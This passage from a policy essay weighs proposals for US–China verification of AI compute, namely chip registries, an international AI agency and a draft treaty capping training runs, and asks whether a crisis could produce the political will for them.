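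A global chip registry would be the most limited of the proposed institutions. According to Ansari, Ramiah and colleagues combine one with limits built into the chips and licenses that work without an internet connection, in a system they call a "Global Compute Pause Button". A registry could begin without the other two parts. It would also be useful for export controls, so governments could justify it even if they never agreed on a training limit. But China has little reason to help American export controls by registering its chips unless it gets something in return, such as access to better chips.

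An international agency could employ the inspectors and keep companies' secrets from the rival government. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA, along with a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA had decades to build its staff and methods, and its members accept that it inspects some countries much more closely than others. A new agency would have to hire chip engineers whom AI companies would pay far more. The United States and China would also be its most powerful members and the main countries it inspected.

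Belfield also proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to develop the most advanced AI. This wouldn't need China's consent, and it would put the largest training runs in fewer places, where they would be easier to monitor. But Beijing would probably see it as an attempt to win the race and respond with a program of its own. As a first step towards an agreement with China, the partnership could easily make matters worse.

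The strictest detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to move any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to a monitored site. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.

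The limit of 16 chips follows from the limit on training, because sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cluster that small poses little danger by itself. Both limits would be very restrictive. DeepSeek's V3 used about four times as much compute as the treaty would allow, and universities and ordinary companies would have to give up control of quite small clusters. A ban on research would be harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper. The draft's supporters can reply that without such a ban, better algorithms would soon make any fixed limit useless.

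### Existing chips and Chinese factories

The millions of AI chips already in use have no secure meters. Under a fixed limit on training, the number of these chips matters more than their share of the world's compute. If total compute doubled every year, their share would fall to one sixteenth after four years, but 15 million H100-equivalents could still complete about 1,900 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year. The US and China would therefore have to register old chips and track them until they were destroyed, or wait for them to wear out.

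Some of these chips are already missing from any record the United States could check. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for chips smuggled into China, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is enough for 36 secret runs a year. China would have to declare these chips, which would mean admitting that its companies had broken American law. An amnesty for declared chips might be necessary, although it would reward smuggling.

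China's own chip production weakens export controls more than it would weaken an agreement. Under an agreement, inspectors would count chips at SMIC as they would at TSMC. Without inspections, outsiders can only estimate how many chips China makes. The head of BIS expected Huawei to make at most 200,000 in 2025. Even that many would be enough for 12 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year if each chip were half as fast as an H100. A chip factory would be harder to hide than a data center because it would need lithography machines, and the few companies that make the best ones know where they delivered them. That knowledge will become less useful as Chinese toolmakers improve. Bessent said that China's own chips are "probably many years behind", but he was defending American policy.

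### Whether a crisis could create the political will

Neither government seems close to accepting any of this. Xi talks about cooperation on safety, but Beijing has not proposed opening Chinese data centers to American inspectors. Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". A day later he said the two countries could work together on safeguards, but added that "whoever wins SI wins". Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their draft treaty does not yet exist.

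Their best hope is that a serious accident would change this, as the Cuban missile crisis did in October 1962. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The crisis made them willing to sign a treaty, but only for tests that each could already detect from outside the other's territory.

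Large data centers are almost the only compute that can be detected that way. If a crisis came in 2027, the governments could begin with chip counts, inspections and a high limit, but they could not have secure meters in most chips until the 2030s. This delay is a good reason to develop and test the meters now, even for people who think an agreement is unlikely. The work would cost little compared with what companies spend on chips, and some of it would also help governments enforce export controls.

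A crisis could also push the two countries further apart. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was serious enough that OpenAI paused some of its training, but when the two countries' leaders met two months later, they agreed only on a dialogue and a way to warn each other. After a worse incident, each government might decide that it could not let the other control the technology first, especially if it blamed the other country rather than AI itself.
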